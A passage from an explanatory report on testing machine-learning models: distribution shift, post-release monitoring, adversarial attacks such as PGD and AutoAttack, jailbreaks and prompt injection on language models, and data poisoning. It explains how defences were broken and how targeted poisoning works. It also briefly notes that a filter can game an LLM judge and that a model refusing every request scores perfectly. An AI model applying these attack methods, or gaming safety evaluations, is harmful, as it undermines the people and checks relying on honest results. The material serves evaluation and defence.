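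Most of those efforts brought little or no benefit on the natural shifts. Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, so it accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation between models. For small adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and blur, predicted natural shifts better than the average across all corruptions, but training on them did not give models substantial effective robustness to natural changes of dataset.

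More training data was the main exception, though the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNet-V2, a model trained on an extra 300 million images lost 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 the baseline predicted. Another model trained on the same extra images did slightly worse than its baseline predicted.

Gojić and colleagues note that later work contradicts this pessimism with a method, DeepAugment, that did comparably well on simulated and real benchmarks. DeepAugment trains a model on images that a second, randomly altered network has distorted. Taori and colleagues tested it, combined with another such method, on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. A likely reason for the difference is that DeepAugment changes an image's style, which is also how a painting differs from a photograph. If so,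 a simulation is good evidence about a real shift only when it resembles that shift, and the X-ray developers should check their simulated scanner noise against at least a few images from the scanner.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

A baseline is useful only if ordinary models lie close to the line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined how often they do, using more than 3,000 trained models. R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2, 0.990 for simulated fog on small photographs, and 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks, and longer training or more data of the same kind only moved a model along its line.

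Not every dataset produces such a line. On Camelyon17, the dataset closest to the invented X-ray problem, models with 95 per cent ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent at the unseen hospital. If the 20 baseline models for the X-ray classifier scattered that widely, 2 points of effective robustness would be indistinguishable from the scatter, so a tester should publish the scatter along with the line. A single straight line also fits poorly when researchers build a test set from images that one model got wrong, because weaker models score near chance on it while accuracy rises steeply among stronger ones.

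Later studies found cases where the line slopes downwards. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found several datasets in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse under shift. On such datasets, a developer who picks the model with the best ordinary test result will miss the models that do best under shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to reverse the correlation.

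Spurious features can have the same effect. A spurious feature is correlated with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, such as a mark that one hospital puts on the X-rays of patients with a certain disease. A model that relies on the mark will be more accurate at that hospital and less accurate at others.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that even when models with higher ordinary accuracy also do better on shifted data overall, they can do worse on parts of it. They trained many models and searched the shifted data for subsets where this happened. In widely used benchmarks, such subsets sometimes made up more than half of the shifted test set. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best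 chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 per cent of patients at another. Models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

A search for reversed subsets will probably find small ones by chance in almost any dataset. But these subsets are large and their patients share medical features, so chance is a poor explanation. The researchers also excluded images that were hard to classify. The finding gives the X-ray developers a reason to compare several candidate models on each subgroup at the fourth hospital, even if the baseline fits the overall results well.

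The upward pattern also appears in recent work. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that changes images by gradually increasing amounts, found that larger models in one family lost less accuracy. When it controlled for ordinary accuracy, however, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was negative (−0.358).

### Training data that already contain the shift

A shifted test set measures robustness to unfamiliar data only if the model has not trained on similar data. This was easy to ensure when models were trained only on ImageNet. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) shows that the web-scale image collection LAION already contains noise, blur, weather effects and compression artifacts like those in ImageNet-C. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it has seen such images before.

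Li and colleagues replaced the familiar corruptions with six that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips. LAION was about 70 from the new test set and about 40 from ImageNet-C by a standard measure of the distance between image collections. The new distortions revealed differences between models whose ImageNet-C scores had levelled off. In a laboratory comparison with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best human observers, so exposure to ordinary corruptions cannot account for all their progress. But cameras and scanners do not produce distortions like bent strips, and a good score on such a test is only indirect evidence of how a model will perform in a hospital.

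CLIP, a model that learns from captioned web images, may need training examples from a domain to perform well on it, but not near-copies of the test images. This would reconcile two experiments that seem to conflict. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that most resembled the test images, and the retrained models performed almost as well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed drawings and other renditions altogether, and the retrained models did consistently worse on renditions than models trained on equally large samples that included them.

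How a tester should handle this depends on the claim being tested. If the X-ray developers had trained on other images from the new scanner, 88 per cent would still be a fair estimate of accuracy on that scanner. But the figure would no longer be evidence that the classifier works on scanners missing from its training data.

### Language models

For a language model, the corresponding shifts are rewordings of a familiar request, subjects missing from the training data, and text written after training ended. Simulated tests have the same problem here. Taori and colleagues cite work by Belinkov and Bisk, who compared artificial and natural one-word substitutions in text and found that robustness to one transferred only slightly to the other.

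*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. It trains each classifier on all but one dataset of prompts, tests it on the dataset held back, and compares the result with that of an ordinary test. For a classifier based on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 8.4 percentage points. Because the held-back dataset is fixed, this gap measures the effect of distribution shift, even though people wrote the malicious prompts to do harm.

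Seven standard remedies changed the result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. None came close to closing the gap, although the tuning was not exhaustive. Removing the part of the model's internal representation that identified a prompt's source dataset gave the worst result, apparently because that part also carried information about whether the prompt was malicious. A developer who tests a prompt filter on a random sample of the datasets it was trained on will therefore overestimate its accuracy on prompts from other sources.

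*OODBench* (2026) compares nine models that take both images and text. It separates images that are merely hard from images that differ from the training distribution. Across the models, the variance in accuracy loss was 4.6 times as large on hard images as on shifted ones, so switching models may help less with shifted images than with hard ones. Models that lost more accuracy on hard images tended to lose less on shifted ones, but with only nine models this pattern could be chance (p = 0.059).

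### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. The software company Epic Systems sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

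Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital system, and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, about 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for chance and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

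At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent) and raised alerts for 6,971 patients (18 per cent of the total). Only about 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Distribution shift explains only part of the difference from Epic's figures. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after the clinician intervened. When a test changes both the hospital and the definition of the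 right answer, the tester can't tell which change lowered the score.

The model had also used antibiotics as a predictor. An antibiotic order is a spurious feature for an early warning because it correlates with sepsis in past records but comes only after somebody suspects the disease. When researchers later limited the model to data from before any tests or treatment, it was no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

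The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a separate comparison of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill. A developer could have listed all of these differences as plausible shifts.

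Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old one at every site. Each site had first tuned the new version on its own past patients, so the study can't show how it performs without this tuning.

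To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. Wong and colleagues also checked performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that it largely followed how common sepsis was in each group.

The unit of measurement also made a large difference. The AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 came from counting each hospital stay once. When the researchers counted every score separately and asked whether sepsis followed at any time during the stay, the AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises earlier studies for relying on only one of these approaches. A comparison between two hospitals is fair only if both results use the same unit.

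### Monitoring after release

A test before release covers only the shifts that have already happened. After release, the inputs and the model's answers are the easiest things to monitor, because neither needs a correct label. A jump in the average brightness of the X-rays could reveal a change to the scanner. In the invented epidemic, alarms became more frequent although accuracy did not change. Accuracy can also fall without changing the number of alarms, if extra false alarms offset the extra missed cases of pneumonia.

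*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy on new data without labels for it. The tester runs several models on the old and new data and records how often pairs of them give the same answer. When the models' accuracies on the two datasets lie on a line, their agreement rates lie on a line with the same slope and intercept. The tester can therefore find the line from unlabelled images and use it to convert a model's known accuracy on the old data into an estimate for the new data. The theory behind an earlier agreement-based method required well-calibrated models, whose stated confidence matches how often they are right. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement could still rank performance well when calibration was poor, with a rank correlation of 0.979 between predicted and actual performance on one set of cell images.

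The method fails on Camelyon17, the dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, where the models' accuracies don't lie on a line. Their agreement doesn't either, so the tester can tell that the method won't work, but a hospital in this position still needs labels to measure accuracy.

Labelling X-rays takes radiologists' time, which limits how quickly a hospital can detect a fall in accuracy. If radiologists at the fourth hospital check 200 X-rays a month and the classifier is right on 88 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 4.5 points either way, so a real fall to 84 per cent could easily go unnoticed for a month or two. Pooling five months of checks narrows the interval to about 2 points either way but delays the warning. If 5 per cent of patients have pneumonia, a random sample of 200 would also contain only about ten cases, too few to measure how many the classifier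 misses. The hospital should therefore check extra X-rays from patients in whom other tests have confirmed pneumonia.

The people who supply the labels should not see the model's answers first. Wong and colleagues faced this problem with sepsis, because their definition of a case depended partly on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and cultures. An alert could therefore appear correct because it had prompted those orders. The researchers compared the rate of sepsis before and after the new model was introduced and found no significant change, which is reassuring but does not rule out the effect. They say that drift from such feedback loops has no standard solution.

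When monitoring finds that accuracy has fallen, the hospital can change the alert threshold, restrict the classifier to patients for whom it still works, or ask the developers to retrain it, subject to the regulators' rules on updating medical devices. A retrained model needs to be tested again on every shift in the list, since retraining may improve accuracy on the new scanner but reduce it on the old ones.

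## Measuring resistance to manipulated inputs

The developers of the hypothetical X-ray classifier claim at least 50 per cent robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the model's parameters and may change every pixel by up to two grey levels. To test this claim, they have to search for harmful alterations themselves. They fix the threat model and the budget, then run several strong attacks, including at least one designed for this classifier. They count an X-ray as safe only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Where they can, they add certificates, which prove that no permitted change to an X-ray alters the model's answer.

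### The attacker's knowledge and budget

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a defender might keep secret: the model's architecture and parameters, the training algorithm and data, any randomness in how the model runs, and access to its answers. They argue that a convincing threat model assumes the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. The X-ray claim also assumes the attacker knows the parameters, which makes the attacker "white-box". Few real attackers know that much, but a result against one who does still holds if the parameters leak.

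Athalye and colleagues see no point in limiting the attacker's computing time. If finding an adversarial example takes one second for one model and ten seconds for another, the second model is no more robust. But every test has to end, so a tester should report how long each attack ran.

The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark, allows changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4 out of 255 on ImageNet. It takes these limits from earlier research. Limits set for such photographs are a poor guide to chest X-rays, in which a faint shadow can decide the diagnosis. The X-ray developers should therefore show radiologists altered and unaltered images and check that the readings agree. If a permitted change alters the radiologists'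 reading, a change in the classifier's answer may be correct.

Developers who are unsure which budget to use can test several. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. A curve of robust accuracy against budget shows a hospital whether the classifier fails gradually or suddenly.

### Projected gradient descent

The most popular attack for such tests is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas PGD computes how the loss depends on each pixel and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Mądry and colleagues write one step as follows, in slightly different notation:

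x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x_t), y)) )

Here x_t is the altered X-ray after t steps and y is its correct label. The gradient, ∇ₓ loss, has one number for each pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. The projection, Π, moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the nearest permitted value.

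Suppose a pixel has a grey level of 120, so the budget lets it range from 118 to 122. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, say 121.2, and α is 0.5. The gradient at this pixel is positive, so the first step takes it to 121.7. The gradient is positive again, and the second step would take the pixel to 122.2, but the projection returns it to 122. The other pixels have also moved, so the gradient here may now be negative, in which case the third step takes the pixel down to 121.5. After perhaps 100 steps, the tester checks the classifier's answer. If it is wrong, the attack has found an adversarial example; otherwise, the tester can start again from another random point.

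The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because the largest-change norm limits each pixel separately. Moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so it helps to move them all. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

PGD can stop at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a more damaging alteration exists elsewhere. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that a few isolated, more damaging alterations might exist.

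PGD also fails for more ordinary reasons, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed. One is a badly chosen step size. Another is the standard loss, called cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A model computes p from its raw scores for the labels. With two labels, the gradient of this loss is:

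−(1 − p) · ∇ₓ(z_correct − z_wrong)

The two z terms are the scores for the correct and the wrong label. When p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

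An attack can avoid this problem by raising z_wrong − z_correct directly, since that difference is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Croce and Hein's loss also divides the difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. On 43 models, PGD with its best fixed step size left an average robust accuracy of 54.84 per cent with cross-entropy and 50.47 per cent with the new loss. Adjusting the step size automatically as well lowered the average by less, to 48.53 per cent. The new loss needs at least three labels, so the X-ray developers, who have two, would use the plain difference.

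### Upper and lower bounds

The developers test the invented classifier on 1,000 original X-rays from the three training hospitals. They first attack it using PGD with cross-entropy loss. They notice that the classifier is almost always certain of its answers and that many gradients are zero, so they design a second, adaptive attack based on the difference in scores.

| Condition | X-rays labelled correctly, out of 1,000 |
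|---|---|
| Unaltered | 940 |
| Random noise of up to two grey levels | 930 |
| First attack | 610 |
| Second attack | 340 |
| Both attacks | 310 |
| Certified correct for every permitted change | 220 |

Random noise makes the classifier misread only ten X-rays, because few of the possible directions of change are harmful, and the attacks also break all ten. If the developers had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported 61 per cent and declared that the claim passed. The average of the two attacks, 47.5 per cent, doesn't reflect a realistic attacker, since one who can run both will use whichever works. Even the 34 per cent from the stronger attack is too high, because 30 of the X-rays that survive it fall to the weaker one. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the attack that does best on it, which gives 31 per cent.

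That figure is an upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy on these X-rays. For each of the other 690, the developers have a permitted image that the classifier gets wrong, which anyone can check, so further attacks can't raise the figure. A third attack may lower it by finding errors on some of the 310 X-rays where the first two attacks found none. Tibo and colleagues therefore treat an attack's success rate as a way to estimate robustness, and define robustness itself without reference to any attack.

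Certification bounds robustness from below. One way to certify an X-ray is to follow ranges through the network instead of single values. Each pixel starts with a range of two grey levels either side of its value, and the method computes the range that each later quantity could take, up to the final scores. Suppose that for one X-ray the pneumonia score must lie between 1.2 and 3.0 and the other score between 0.1 and 0.9. The pneumonia score is then higher for every alteration within the two-level limit. If the ranges are 0.8 to 3.4 and 0.1 to 1.1, they overlap, and the method cannot certify the X-ray. It may still be safe, because perhaps no single alteration produces both the lowest pneumonia score and the highest opposing score. The 220 certified X-rays are therefore a lower bound on the number that are safe.

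The remaining 90 are undecided, so the true robust accuracy on this test set lies between 22 and 31 per cent. For similar X-rays in general, the range widens to roughly 19 to 34 per cent, because the 1,000 tested are only a sample. An exact figure is usually impractical to compute. Croce and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method stays fast as the network grows.

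The claim is false, since even the upper bound is far below 50 per cent. Attacks can refute a claim of this kind, but proving one requires certificates. If the model had still classified 600 X-rays correctly under attack and the certificates had still covered 220, the developers could have said only that their attacks had failed to refute the claim.

Certified robust accuracy is often well below the true figure, especially for models not trained for certification. Such training can close the gap, but it can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. One model trained this way on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent on CIFAR-10 and an accuracy of 32.64 per cent under attack, so its robustness is known almost exactly, but it labels only 44.73 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

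### Defences that failed better tests

The drop from 61 to 31 per cent in the invented example has real precedents. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that had been presented as resistant to white-box attackers but without proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the attack had no useful gradient to follow. Some included a step that has no gradient, some altered the image at random, and others ran such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

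Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly by approximating the missing gradients or averaging them over the random alterations. They used the threat models that the defences' developers had set. One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8 per cent, and they dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradients over the random resizing reduced accuracy to zero.

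Adversarial training kept most of its measured robustness as attacks grew stronger over the years. Mądry and colleagues had reported 46 per cent robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model, and RobustBench now lists it at 44.04 per cent. Their method trains the model on the altered inputs that PGD finds and does not hide the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues also describe checks that can reveal a faulty attack. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, and an attacker who knows the parameters should do at least as well as one who can only send queries. Random sampling should not find errors that the gradient attack missed. A larger budget should produce more errors, and an unlimited one should bring accuracy to zero. With a budget of 255 grey levels, an attacker can turn any X-ray into any other, so an attack that leaves the classifier 20 per cent accurate probably has a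 fault, unless the classifier always gives the same answer. These checks take little effort, and readers of a robustness report can ask for them.

Testing practice appeared to improve quickly. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. But when Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

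Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. Many of those papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had chosen a loss that was a poor measure of whether an attack succeeded, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could have missed an adversarial example. Several defences that included adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because a model trained against a weak attack learns to resist only weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that each defence needs its own.

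The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so the share that failed can't be generalised to all defences. Their results do show that a report of testing against an adaptive attack is, by itself, weak evidence of robustness. Readers need to know how the attack took account of the defence, and preferably who carried it out, since a defence's developers have little reason to look for a stronger attack once their own has failed.

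### Standard test suites

Croce and Hein instead automated as much as they could. Their suite, AutoAttack, consists of two versions of PGD with different losses and an automatic step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and an attack that uses only the model's scores. The last one needs no gradients, so it can find errors even when a model's gradients are hidden. In RobustBench, each attack runs only on the images that the model still classified correctly after the previous attacks, so the final count includes only images that withstood all four.

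Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10 per cent. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and said it was not the ultimate attack.

RobustBench is a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues run the suite themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, use random components, or run an optimisation procedure for each input, because standard attacks are unreliable on these. The software raises a warning when a result looks doubtful, and the leaderboard shows a lower figure if anyone finds a better attack. The leaderboard's figures for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels out of 255, include the following.

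| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top entry, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top model trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. It is almost as accurate on ordinary images as the undefended model, but the attacks still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. Progress on harder tasks has been slower. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best entry has an accuracy of 75.22 per cent on ordinary images and 42.66 per cent under attack.

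The CIFAR-10 ranking has changed little since 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, counted 98 robust models in the ranking, all published between 2018 and 2024. The table therefore shows the best result on the leaderboard, but newer models not listed there may have done better.

The leaderboard also provides some evidence on whether standard tests can replace adaptive ones. In all but five of its 99 rows, the best available estimate of robust accuracy is within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's. The five exceptions are models with an unusual component or a mixture of networks. One of them scored 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack and 64.20 under a later attack. Another would have ranked first with 75.28 per cent, but an attack that approximated the gradient of its added component reduced this to 73.10. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues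 overturned fell from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent. AutoAttack seems to be accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks but to overestimate the robustness of networks with new elements. The evidence is incomplete, because researchers may not have tried hard to break some of the other 94 models.

Relying on one attack can make a model look more robust than it is. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for robust ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images under both PGD with 100 steps and AutoAttack. For eleven of the classifiers, accuracy was between 2.3 and 6 points lower under AutoAttack. The ranking could also change. One model led another by 2.4 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.7 under AutoAttack, though a gap that small could be chance on 1,000 images.

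For the hypothetical X-ray classifier, a standard suite of attacks would be a sensible start, with the losses adapted to two labels. If the developers then added a filter that cleans up images before classification, they would need a new adaptive attack that accounts for the filter.

### Whether small budgets describe real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that the usual threat model is unrealistic, because few real attackers have to keep their changes tiny. People in industry also question its realism. *Ares* (2022) reports that the model leaves practitioners unmotivated, and cites a survey in which organisations knew about adversarial examples but had no tools to deal with them. One respondent said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". *Ares* proposes simulating attacker and defender as two learning agents with opposing goals, so that a test covers a whole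 system and a sequence of moves.

Croce and colleagues accept part of the criticism, calling resistance to small changes necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend the small budget on similar grounds and add that it let researchers compare methods numerically. Resistance to small changes is necessary because an attacker allowed to make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails under the small budget also fails under the large one.

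This holds only for attackers who can set pixel values directly. Someone with a sticker can greatly change a small patch of a road sign but cannot brighten every pixel in the camera's image by two levels. A model's result on the small-budget test therefore may not predict whether it resists stickers. Athalye and colleagues also mention that adversarial training under the largest-change norm gives only limited protection against changes that are small by some other measure.

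For the X-ray classifier, the small-budget test is a minimum check against an intruder who can edit files in the image archive. A carmaker worried about stickers would do better to optimise sticker patterns against its own classifier, print them, and photograph them from a moving car. The small-budget test takes little enough effort to run first, but it should not replace the test with printed stickers.

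The test also has uses beyond security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that small input changes can reduce a classifier's accuracy from above human level to that of random guessing, and treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. On this view, a low score matters even if nobody ever attacks the system, because it shows that the model reaches its answers differently from a person. That is a good reason to research robustness, but a hospital would need evidence that the difference affects its own patients.

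### Language models

Language models take almost any text as input and can produce almost any text in reply, so tests of them lack much of what makes the X-ray test definite. Rando and colleagues argue that the problem of attacks on these models is harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two kinds of attack manipulate the input. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get past the model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, somebody places instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make the model do something its user did not ask for.

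Tests of whether a language model can be made to give harmful answers almost always drop the budget and allow any prompt. With an X-ray, the budget keeps the altered image close enough to the original for its label to stay correct. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no original for the prompt to stay close to. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless in a test of an image classifier because the attacker could simply train it to be wrong.

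Searching for attacks on language models is also harder. PGD can move a pixel by half a grey level, but words have no intermediate values, and gradients are much less useful for choosing which word to try next. When Rando and colleagues wrote, skilled people still found worse failures than automated methods did. The result of a language-model test therefore depends heavily on who carried it out and for how long, and there is no equivalent of AutoAttack to set a common minimum standard. Rando and colleagues report that most models can still produce harmful output under attack.

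An X-ray label can be marked right or wrong, but deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Such judges are less reliable than people, and some count every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defence that filters output in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through the harmful answers that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would also score perfectly, so the tester has to measure how well the model handles ordinary requests too. Companies also update many models without announcing it, so a later tester may be unable to repeat the result.

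Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in general, but they see hardly any improvement in worst-case security. This distinction matters a great deal where a single successful attack could do serious harm. It matters less to a company whose main problem is casual misuse, because a model that is harder to attack in general can deter people who give up after a few attempts.

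They recommend that researchers study narrow, formally defined problems alongside the realistic ones, for instance by limiting an attack to a prefix of fixed length. Product testers can similarly replace the untestable claim "The assistant is safe" with a narrower one, such as "The assistant never sends an email because of instructions in a message it has received." That event would appear in a log, so no judge is necessary. The tester should record the model's version, the number of attempts, the skill of the attackers and the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant still completes.

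The result is still only an upper bound on robustness. If 300 attempts all fail, the success rate of similar attempts is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But attackers do not pick their attempts at random from the tester's list, and with no limit on the input, there is no certificate to provide a lower bound.

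## Checking training data and models for errors and tampering

The tests for shift and attack take the trained model as given, but faults in its training data or stored parameters can also make it fail. Wrong labels in the training data, called label noise, are the accidental counterpart of data poisoning. A failing memory chip can change a stored parameter. An intruder can also change parameters deliberately, which is one form of model poisoning. With the same number of changes, an attacker usually does far more damage than random errors do.

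### Why chosen errors do more harm

Huber's work of 1964 gave statisticians their standard model of bad data. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, describes it as a mixture:

P_observed = (1 − η) · P + η · Q

P is the distribution the statistician wants to learn about, η (eta) is the share of bad data, and Q is the distribution of the bad data. An opponent may choose Q, but Q could also describe a clerk's typing errors. Kamath names both curators' mistakes and poisoning attacks as causes of contamination.

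Suppose 100 measurements should all be zero, but a few are wrong.

| The 100 values | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 95 at zero, five with random errors (0.8, −0.5, 0.3, −0.9, 0.6) | 0.003 | 0 |
| 95 at zero, five at 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| 99 at zero, one at 5,000 | 50 | 0 |

The random errors are small and partly cancel out. An opponent can put all five bad values on the same side, as far away as they like, and even one such value can move the mean without limit. The median is the middle value in sorted order, so it depends on how many values lie on each side, not how far away they are.

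The median stays at exactly zero here only because the good values are identical. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, five bad values far out on one side would move the median by about 0.07. For data of this kind, Kamath gives the median's error as roughly 1/√n + η, where n is the number of values and η is the share of them that are bad. Collecting more data shrinks only the first term if that share stays the same.

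*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that Huber's opponent cannot see the good data and can only add to it, roughly like someone who contributes images to a public X-ray collection. The strong contamination model allows a stronger opponent, who inspects the whole dataset and then replaces any share η of it, as an employee with access to the hospital's archive could. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) also defines an intermediate, "oblivious" opponent, who can coordinate the bad values but has not seen the good ones. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) proves that any method that withstands the strong opponent, and uses no randomness of its own, also copes with extreme values that arise by chance.

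An X-ray has many thousands of pixels, and the median does not extend easily to so many dimensions. According to Kamath, every method known before 2016 had either a running time that grew exponentially with the number of dimensions or an error that grew with that number. Two research groups then found efficient methods. They used the fact that bad points cannot move the mean far without also increasing the data's spread in some direction, so an algorithm can look for a direction with too much spread and discount the points responsible. The algorithm needs to know how much spread the good data should have. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody knows this for images.

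### Wrong labels and poisoned examples

The invented X-ray classifier's training set has 10,000 images, of which 120 show pneumonia in bedridden patients. If 100 labels were wrong at random, about one of those 120 images would be mislabeled. An attacker could instead relabel 100 of the 120 as "no pneumonia", and the classifier would probably learn to miss the disease in bedridden patients. If such cases are equally rare in the test set, overall accuracy would fall by little more than one percentage point.

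Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two kinds of poisoning. One lowers a model's overall performance, which ordinary accuracy measurements usually reveal. The other, targeted poisoning, changes the model's answers for a few inputs or one subgroup. They call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for those aimed at subgroups. Some attackers don't need to change labels. For example, they can submit files to a malware-detection service, and the service's own antivirus tools will label them.

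Documented real attacks include those on Gmail's spam filter, the malware service VirusTotal, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted within 24 hours in 2016. All three systems kept learning from new data after release. A hospital that retrains its classifier on each month's X-rays therefore gives an attacker more opportunities than one that trains it once on a fixed archive.

### Faults in stored parameters and bought components

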